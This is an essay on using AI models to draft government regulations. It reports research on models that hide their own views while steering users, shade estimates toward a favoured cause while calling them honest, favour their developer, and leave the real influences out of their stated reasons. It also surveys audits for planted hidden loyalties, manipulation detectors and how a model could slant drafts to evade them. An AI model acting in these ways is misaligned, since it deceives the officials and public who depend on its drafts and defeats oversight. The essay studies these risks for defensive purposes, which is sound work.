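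When the models had to argue for a side, they followed the request almost perfectly. The request's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the model's own influence was close to zero. The models differed much more in the discussions. On public policy, three of them mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

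Across all topics, the model criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of its discussion replies when it had chosen the opposing side, and in 16% when it had chosen the user's side. In 85% of the critical replies, it did not disclose that it had a view of its own.

Drafting from complete instructions is most like arguing for a given side, which is reassuring because steering is more likely when an official asks for advice, such as what the deadline should be. The experiment didn't cover the most common drafting task, which is to carry out one side's policy while filling in details the instructions leave open. The judges scored which side a whole reply supported, so a model could get a perfect score for defending strict leak reporting while slipping in a generous exemption.

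A model that replies neutrally may still have a preference. Ministral 14B almost always took the user's side on public policy. Yet a simple program that read the model's internal calculations was 88% accurate at identifying which side the model had chosen, compared with 53% for a baseline guess.

### Can a model's values change its facts?

A preamble contains estimates as well as arguments. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's values can affect its estimates. The paper uses "values" to mean consistent preferences, such as for good causes or for the company that made the model.

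In one test, a user asked for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause or a bad one, depending on which side of a threshold the estimate fell. In one run, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. The model's working estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and its final answer was 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Qwen models often stated openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

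Regulations can face a similar threshold, such as the $100 million annual effect that triggers White House review. If a model favored a rule with a true cost of $105 million a year, an estimate of $95 million could help the rule avoid that review. Nobody seems to have tested whether models shade estimates this way.

Betley and colleagues also tested whether models favor their own developers. A user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was its own developer, Anthropic, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers warn against using these results to rank models, because they developed the tests mainly on Claude. Many of the effects were also small.

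*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) made a similar comparison using news stories and found that some models play down their own maker's controversies more than those of other companies. This matters most when an agency uses a commercial model to draft rules for AI companies, since the rules would apply to the model's developer.

A model may also favor the person it works for. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, told models they reported to a chief executive. The models were significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings, although nobody had asked them to help with the bonus. General warnings about conflicts of interest didn't eliminate the effect. Similarly, a model drafting for a manager whose performance target is a low number of reported leaks might define "leak" narrowly without being asked.

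### Influences missing from the stated reasons

An official could ask a model to explain its choices, but the explanation may leave out what mattered. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a way to find such omissions. They had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. Their method works like this:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
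2. It writes two versions of each application that differ in only one of those features.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. A program checks whether the feature changes decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain.
5. If it does, an AI judge checks whether the stated reasons mention it. The researchers count the feature as a hidden influence if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

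Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the debts as a reason to refuse one loan but as an acceptable risk in the other.

The researchers tested the method by instructing a model to apply a bias without mentioning it in its reasoning. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases, or 85%.

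Decisions to approve or refuse are easier to compare than regulations, but the method could be adapted. A tester could write two instructions for the leak rule that differ only in whether the largest operator is a private company or a city-owned utility, and compare the deadlines in the drafts. The method finds only influences that a person or a model has proposed testing, so it would miss a preference for one brand of leak detector if no pair of instructions varied the brand.

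### How well can AI judges detect manipulation?

A cheaper check is to have a second model read each draft for signs of manipulation. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how well this works on chatbot replies. They had models write replies containing ten types of manipulation, such as political framing and covert product promotion, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary replies. They told some AI judges which type to look for and gave others only a general description of manipulation.

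| Judge | Missed, type known | False alarms, type known | Missed, type unknown | False alarms, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Stronger models than these now exist, but GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, was no better overall than GPT-4.1. The researchers also made the manipulation obvious and kept it within a single reply. A slanted exemption in a 100-page rule would probably be harder to find.

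As with citation checks, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when real faults are rare. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 drafts and 10 of them are slanted. Its detector catches 80% of the slanted drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

slanted drafts flagged = 10 × 0.80 = 8

honest drafts flagged = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

share of flags that are right = 8 ÷ (8 + 49.5) = 14%

Two slanted drafts get through, and about six in seven flags are false alarms, so a flag would be poor grounds for accusing anyone.

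Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every slanted draft. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts are slanted. If the detector caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 5% of the honest drafts, only 17% of its flags would be right. If it caught 8 but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the honest drafts, 62% of its flags would be right.

An auditor who expects to find a hidden goal may also report one that doesn't exist. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an AI auditor 50 answers at a time from a Llama model with no planted goal. When the questions had asked the model directly about hidden goals, the auditor correctly found none only 8% of the time. It usually reported a vague goal, such as maximizing user engagement. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

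### Can an audit find a hidden objective?

An agency could have someone audit the model before buying it, instead of checking drafts one by one. Researchers test audits by planting a hidden behavior in a model and checking whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, some with a hidden opposition to AI regulation. Their AI investigator did best when other models wrote varied questions for it to ask. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior.

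A narrow loyalty is especially hard to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favor a particular politician only in certain circumstances. Auditors who could only converse with the models found almost nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then they seldom detected the loyalty. Checking the training data worked better, but was less precise when the planted examples made up a smaller share of the data. An agency would therefore learn more from access to the training data than from a long conversation with the model, but few developers are likely to grant that access.

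*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a planted preference easier to see. Training a model to prefer something also slightly changes the probabilities it gives to words on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained a small add-on to make the original model, which lacked the preference, imitate the suspect model's probabilities. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly learned the most consistent one, which was the preference. With the add-on, the original model expressed the preference openly enough for an ordinary audit to detect.

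The share of audit sessions that identified a planted preference rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for the soft drink Fanta. The gains were smaller on a second family of models, where the share rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

The method requires the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities. An agency that uses a commercial model through a chat window has neither. A drafting bias would probably also be more complicated than a preference for one animal, since a model could favor industry through definitions in one rule and penalties in another. Talaei and colleagues leave political framing for future work.

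Looking inside a model can also make up for having few examples of its output. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested programs that detect when a model is lying, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program trained on the text of 3,000 conversations scored 0.90. One trained on 100 conversations scored 0.92 if it could also read one layer of the model's internal calculations. A program with that access and 3,000 conversations scored 0.98.

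Unlike a lie, a drafting preference may have no definite right answer to check it against. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that tools that help find planted behaviors may not help find those that arise naturally. So an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden preference, particularly if nobody intended to create one.

### How many drafts would reveal a small slant?

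An agency can also look for a pattern in a model's choices without access to its internal calculations. Suppose an unbiased drafter would favor operators on an open choice 50% of the time, and the model does so 55% of the time. The number of drafts needed to detect the difference is

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. A larger slant would take far fewer drafts to detect, about 47 if the model favored operators 70% of the time.

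An agency that writes 20 rules a year would take 39 years to produce 780 drafts. A tester can have the model write practice drafts much faster, but those drafts need to come from many different instructions to be independent. Comparing two models would take about 1,560 drafts from each, because the tester must estimate both rates.

Even a shift of five percentage points can justify this effort. If agencies let the same model make 1,000 such choices a year, about 50 more would favor operators than under an unbiased drafter, and no official reading a single rule would notice anything unusual.

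A clear result still wouldn't show where the slant came from. Camargo (2026) points out in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that people receive the output of a whole system, which can include hidden instructions, retrieved documents and software that adjusts the probabilities of words. Suppose a model is equally likely to start the 24 hours at "discovery" or "confirmation". If software multiplies the odds of "confirmation" by 1.5, the system will choose it 60% of the time. A different model could choose it 60% of the time without that software. Camargo proves that nobody can distinguish the two from their output alone. The proof shows that such steering is possible, but Camargo doesn't claim that any company does it.

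### Saved prompts, stated reasons and rival models

Three remedies could help an agency without requiring it to audit the model itself. Each works better for some sources of hidden advocacy than for others:

| Source | Saved prompts | A reason for each uninstructed choice | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's undisclosed aim | Reveal it if the user typed it | Little help, because the model treats the aim as an instruction | No help, because every model gets the same instruction |
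| Lobbyist text in the prompt | Reveal it | May reveal it if the model names its source | Reveal it only if one model drafts without the text |
| Lobbyist text in the training data | No help | Reveals the choice but perhaps not the cause | May reveal it if the other models learned from different text |
| The developer's interest | Little help | Reveals the choice but perhaps not the cause | May reveal it if the developers' interests differ |
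| Values acquired in training | No help | Reveals the choice but perhaps not the cause | May reveal them if the models' values differ |

Saving prompts takes little effort and helps an investigator trace where a clause came from, such as the cooling waiver in Kingsland's ordinance. Along with the user's messages, an agency would need to save any pasted or retrieved documents, the model's version and the vendor's hidden instructions. Even a complete record would not reveal software that adjusts word probabilities, because it adds no text to the prompt. Camargo discusses attestation, a cryptographic check on which software produced an output, as one way to detect such software.

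Asking the model for its reasons helps officials before a rule takes effect. The model would list every choice that its instructions didn't settle and give its reason for each, such as "The 24 hours start at confirmation, to avoid mistaken reports." The official could then change the starting point to discovery. The list would be useful even if the stated reason wasn't the real one, since the official mainly needs to know that a choice exists. An incomplete list is more dangerous than a false reason, because it could make the official think that someone had checked everything. A reader who hasn't seen the list could also look for such choices, and any that the list omits would deserve a closer look.

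Comparing drafts from rival models helps to find choices that nobody listed. An agency could give the leak rule's instructions to models from three developers and compare the results provision by provision. If two drafts start the 24 hours when a leak is discovered and one starts them when it is confirmed, the official should decide which is right, because the majority could be wrong. The difference may also be harmless. The constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko collected varied a good deal between model families, even though nobody had planted a hidden aim.

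Three drafts can also agree for a bad reason, such as all three models having learned from the same old regulations or received the same trade association's text. The agency can test for the influence of the association's text by having one model draft without it. If the rule is about AI, the models' developers may all want the same exemption, so someone with no stake in the industry should write one of the drafts.

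## How could the signals be combined in one training programme?

Whoever trains a drafting model has to decide what to reward. The table compares the available feedback signals. Its ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has measured all of these signals on the same drafts.

| Signal | Delay | Drafts covered | Noise | Interests it tends to favor | How easily a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
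| Program checks | Seconds | All | Low | Nobody's in particular | Hard, but a draft can pass with policy gaps |
| Expert corrections and choices | Hours to weeks | Hundreds or thousands | Medium | The experts' own policy views | Fairly easily, with confident, polished text |
| Rubrics and AI judges | Seconds | All that have a rubric | Medium to high | Those of the rubric's writers | Easily, by adding whatever earns points |
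| Public comments | Months | Published proposals | High | Organized groups, especially industry | Easily, with vague wording |
| Court rulings | Years | About 17% of major rules, probably far fewer others | High | People who can afford to sue | Fairly easily, by weakening the rule |
| Measured results | Years or decades | Very few | Very high | Those of whoever chooses the measure | Fairly easily, by defining "leak" so that few leaks count |
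| Neutrality and advocacy tests | Days | Practice drafts | Low with enough drafts | Those of whoever picks the reference answers | Easily, by moving the slant to an untested clause |

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every practice draft within seconds, which rules out comments, lawsuits and results as rewards. These slow signals are still useful for testing because they come from people the developer doesn't control.

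### A plan for training

The plan below is a proposal. Nobody is known to train a drafting model this way, and most of the plan's choices are based on arguments rather than experimental results.

The programme starts by training the model to imitate expert corrections. Each example needs an instruction as well as a draft, and agencies rarely keep the instructions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, had a similar problem when they built a tool for Colorado's unemployment office, where staff write follow-up questions to people who claim benefits and to their former employers. They had the old questions but no instructions, so they asked language models to write an instruction that could have produced each set. They then trained a small model on 46,000 examples, all from staff whom managers considered among the most experienced.

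Developers could do the same with old regulations. But an instruction reconstructed from a finished rule would probably mention every choice in it, so the model would get no practice at spotting gaps. Developers could create gaps by deleting details. Suppose a full instruction for the leak rule has ten details and the developers remove three. A program can count how many of the three the model marks as open, and how many of the other seven it marks by mistake. The reward should penalize both missed gaps and mistaken marks, because a model penalized only for missed gaps would learn to mark everything.

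This exercise covers only the gaps that the developers created, and real instructions have many more. In the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2025), Manfred Kohler takes a one-sentence EU rule that businesses may sell only safe products and lists dozens of questions it leaves open. One is how likely an injury must be before a product is unsafe, and another is whether the maker has to consider children playing with it. No official can answer dozens of questions about every sentence, so experts would also have to teach the model which ones matter. In the same issue, Roy Lee rates how well several AI systems find the questions that officials should settle before drafting begins.

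Program checks and rubrics then supply the reward for practice drafts:

reward = share of program checks passed × rubric score

Because the two scores are multiplied, an almost empty draft earns almost nothing, even though it has no cross-references to get wrong. If a program can't tell whether a draft passes, it should report that instead of guessing. The House drafting office already has a tool that does something similar. It shows how a bill would change the US Code and, according to The Next Web, returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence.

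Developers should pick the AI judge that applies the rubrics at random for each draft, because a model can learn to exploit a single judge's mistakes. Suppose there are three judges, and each wrongly gives 0.3 extra for a different trick. If a trick lowers the rest of the score by 0.15, it would still gain 0.15 overall when the judge that rewards it marks every draft, so the model would learn it. With random selection, the trick would earn only 0.1 extra on average and lose 0.05 overall. This doesn't help with mistakes that all the judges share, so lawyers should mark the legal substance of a sample of drafts. The AI judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* came close to the examiners only on style.

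### Why hold back comments and court rulings?

Under the plan, developers would keep public comments and court rulings for evaluation. To use a ruling, they would give the model the statute and the evidence the agency had, ask it to write its own version of the passage the court struck down, and have lawyers check whether the draft repeats the fault. To use comments, they would check whether the model had flagged the issues the public later raised.

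A model that has trained on a ruling may do well on that case just by remembering the answer, which is a reason to keep the rulings used for testing out of training. The drawback is that rulings decided by how a regulation was drafted are scarce and are some of the best training material available. A model that never trains on them may repeat the same faults.

The objection is right about older rulings. A language model has probably read many of them in its first stage of training, so they make poor tests anyway. Developers could train the model on those and test it only on rulings issued after its training data ends. On the same assumptions as before, that would leave about 56 usable rulings a year. The measured success rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points after one year and 9 after two, so developers could detect a large improvement but not a small one.

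Developers could divide comments by date too, keeping each rulemaking whole because the preamble repeats what the comments say.

### Why never reward a neutrality test?

The reward excludes tests for neutrality and hidden advocacy. A model rewarded for passing the test of five open choices could keep its slant elsewhere, and one rewarded for getting past a manipulation detector would learn to slant drafts in ways the detector misses. Either test would then stop giving useful warnings.

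The gains from Phan and colleagues' training for balance did, however, carry over to Anthropic's separate test. Developers may therefore be able to train for even-handedness with one set of exercises if they use a different, secret set to decide whether the model is fit for use. If the model fails, they should look for the cause in its training material and test it again on new instructions. Even choosing the best of 20 versions by test score is a mild form of training on the test, so developers should reserve one set of instructions to use only once, at the end.

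### The leak rule under this plan

Suppose an official asks the trained model for the leak rule, specifying only the 24-hour deadline for large leaks and the 50-mile exemption. The model returns a draft with blanks in it, and a list of choices:

| Open choice | Alternatives | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| When do the 24 hours begin? | When the operator finds the leak, or when it confirms the leak's size | The later start means fewer mistaken reports but slower warnings |
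| When do the 50 miles count? | When the operator finds the leak, or on 1 January each year | A yearly count is simpler, but it ignores pipeline bought since January |
| Do related companies count together? | Yes, or no | Counting them separately lets a large company split up to avoid the rule |

The blanks matter because the official has to fill them in before the rule can proceed. An official could accept a default starting point without thinking about it, as easily as Kingsland's city manager answered "yes" when ChatGPT offered to write a set of fees. A lawyer or a rival model should check the last column, because a slanted description of the alternatives could steer the choice.

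Suppose the official chooses discovery for the first two and "yes" for the third. The model completes the text, and programs check its references and numbers. The official can then try the rule on invented cases. The *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), from Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, describes a free tool for this. A drafter rewrites a provision as a set of "if" conditions, and software turns them into an interactive map. The official clicks each condition, such as "the operator has at least 50 miles of pipeline", to mark it as met or not met, and the map shows whether the duty applies. The tool uses ordinary logic to reach the answer, which is safer because, as the office warns, language models on their own are unreliable at applying law to facts. The public version isn't suitable for confidential drafts, so an agency would need its own copy.

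After the agency publishes the proposal, a union might point out that a worker who reports a leak could be fired for it. If the model's list never mentioned protection for workers, the developers would record a miss. They might then ask experts to write new training examples about the people who have to carry out a rule, but they wouldn't subtract the miss from any reward. A court ruling might follow some years later, and the developers could use it to test a later model.

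The agency would also have a record of who decided what. If someone asked why the 24 hours begin at discovery, the file would show the alternatives the official saw and the one they picked.

### Should agencies use AI to write rules at all?

Public Citizen opposes using AI at any stage of rulemaking, so it would reject this plan. In its memo, Skerry argues that staff would have to verify every item the model relied on and look for evidence it had missed, which would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves. Skerry also argues that writing rules involves moral judgements that a model can't make, such as how much clean air is worth. Someone could test the first argument by timing both approaches. The second would apply even if AI drafts were perfect, although it has less force against a plan that leaves those judgements to an official.

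The memo still lists safeguards in case agencies go ahead. They include testing before use, consulting federal workers and their unions, and publishing reports that compare AI systems with human alternatives.

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making, but Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that. A saved list of the legislator's choices would provide some evidence, though it couldn't show whether the legislator had thought about them. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a ban has to be precise about what it forbids and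 for whom. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both houses and then approval by voters.

Ascher and Lewis start from existing law. They think it requires human involvement, which they call "a floor, not a ceiling" and would apply to reading comments as well as drafting. A federal appeals court has said that officials who rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries may fail in their duty to consider comments, and Ascher and Lewis think a model's summaries could create the same problem.

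Nobody can enforce such standards without knowing where an agency used AI, and agencies don't acknowledge using it in particular rules, as Legal Theory Blog notes. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests asking for the information in public comments, since an agency has to answer significant ones. His organization did this with a proposed rule on federal employment. It asked:

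- whether and how the agency had used AI
- which product it used, and how it chose and bought it
- what data the product was trained on, and whether anyone had adapted it for the task
- what prompts staff entered and what the product produced
- how staff used and checked the output
- how the agency protected private data
- whether anyone outside the agency had supplied, modified or used the AI

Ascher concedes that the law may not require disclosure of every use. The prompts may reveal the most. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned in Government Executive that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. The final rule would show no sign of that instruction. An agency that followed the plan above could answer most of Ascher's questions from its files. It should also provide the list of choices, which he didn't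 ask for.

### Would AI make agencies more accountable?

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, warned that officials may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions, and that delegating to AI may undermine a government's legitimacy. Caputo has since argued more hopefully that AI could help agencies reason and remember better and make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that this assumes the reasons an agency publishes are the ones it acted on. If officials choose a rule for political reasons and justify it afterwards, AI will give them a better justification for the same rule.

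Broughel, an economist, adds that AI may make the comments agencies receive less informative. Detailed comments used to take a lot of effort to write, which suggested that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. With AI, they take little effort. If agencies respond by discounting all detailed comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to send them. This would also affect the training plan, because AI may have written the new comments, while the older ones, which are more likely to be human, may already be in the model's training data.

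In a note published with Broughel's article, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could create some of those incentives if Congress, courts and the public used it to check agencies' work. Someone who lives beside a pipeline could ask a model whether the studies in the preamble support the 50-mile exemption.

If Broughel is right, agencies that adopt AI will write longer and more persuasive preambles but change their proposals no more often when someone finds a real flaw. Caputo would expect outsiders using AI to find more real flaws and agencies to fix more of them. Researchers could test this by having experts pick out the well-founded objections to a sample of rules, without knowing which agencies used AI, and then counting how many led to changes. The list of choices in the training plan wouldn't show who is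 right, because an official can pick an alternative for a reason that isn't recorded in the file.

### The case for speed

The Trump administration's argument for AI drafting is mostly about speed, and slow rulemaking does harm people. PHMSA finished its valve rule more than eleven years after the San Bruno fire. Public comments can also overwhelm an agency. *How Can AI Improve The Regulatory Process?* (Chenok and Huth, 2023) cites a 2020 rulemaking on environmental reviews that drew more than 1.1 million comments, and argues that AI could help agencies answer every substantive one.

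But people can feel they are working faster without getting more done. In a three-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, many staff reported saving time, but the department found no improvement in productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. Supporters of AI drafting should therefore be ready to show that it shortens the whole process, including the time lawyers spend on corrections. If it does so without adding faults, opponents should take that seriously.

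In Britain, officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check and criticize their drafts, and a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text, according to the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini write drafts and staff check them. The British approach is more cautious and seems better, because expert reviewers often overlook errors in fluent text.

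### A trial that a drafting office could run

No drafting office appears to have published a blind comparison of human, AI and joint drafts. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which writes the country's laws, has come closest. Its prototype writes explanatory notes, the plain summaries that accompany a bill. The notes were much better when the model worked on small sections than on a whole bill, according to Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries*. Larger models generally wrote better notes, but their mistakes were harder to catch. *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, by Catalyst, the company that built the prototype, describes letting drafters compare several versions so that they wouldn't trust one too readily. The office did not measure whether the tool saved time.

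Other comparisons have been narrow. In *Legislation for AI Legislation with AI*, Hill compared ChatGPT's definition of domestic violence with a human one and judged the human one better. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) reports promising results from ChatGPT and Grok, but their task was to analyze an existing defense bill and suggest improvements.

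The Colorado study is a better guide to how a trial should work. Magesh and colleagues gave eight staff members old unemployment claims and had them write follow-up questions, using the AI tool in some weeks but not others. Six reviewers then compared the results without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight staff members called the tool useful. It saved them an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. The tool would have looked successful if the study had only compared questions written by the model alone with the ones the office had originally sent, because reviewers preferred the model's by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred what staff wrote without AI during the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. The staff may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they were in a study.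 The tool seemed to help two of them, whose unaided questions were weaker than their colleagues'. The model was small, so a current one might do better.

A drafting office could adapt this design:

1. Experts write 60 instructions, each about as long as the one for the leak rule, and secretly record the gaps in each.
2. Twelve drafters each take ten instructions, five alone and five with AI. Every instruction goes to one drafter working alone and another working with AI.
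3. The AI also drafts all 60 by itself, which brings the total to 180 drafts.
4. An editor puts every draft in the same format without changing its meaning.
5. Three reviewers compare each pair of drafts for the same instruction, without knowing where they came from.

The editor's step is needed because style can reveal who wrote a draft. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, graders marked anonymous scripts but often commented that an answer looked AI-generated. Reviewers should also guess who wrote each draft, so the office can check whether their guesses affected their choices.

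The office should publish what it will measure before anyone starts, so that it can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. In Colorado, judging by staff satisfaction would have led to a very different conclusion from judging by quality. The main measures could be the reviewers' choices, the number of legal errors, the share of recorded gaps that the drafter raised, and the total hours, including time spent correcting the draft.

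If each draft took four hours and each comparison 20 minutes, the drafters would need 480 hours and the reviewers 180. With 60 instructions, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if reviewers preferred one kind of draft 68% of the time. For the same chance of detecting a 60% preference, it would need about 194 instructions, and more if the drafters' skills varied widely. An office with more staff could also split the joint drafts into two groups, one where the AI writes first and one where it only criticizes, to compare the American and British arrangements.

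If the joint drafts took fewer hours than the human ones and had no more errors, Public Citizen's claim about checking would be hard to defend for drafting, though its claim about assembling evidence would need a separate test. If the AI's own drafts had more errors or raised fewer of the gaps, the time saved by the 20-minute Gemini draft would not seem worth the loss in quality. A trial like this couldn't settle the dispute between Caputo and Broughel, because the experts would invent the instructions and no official would have a political reason to prefer one answer.
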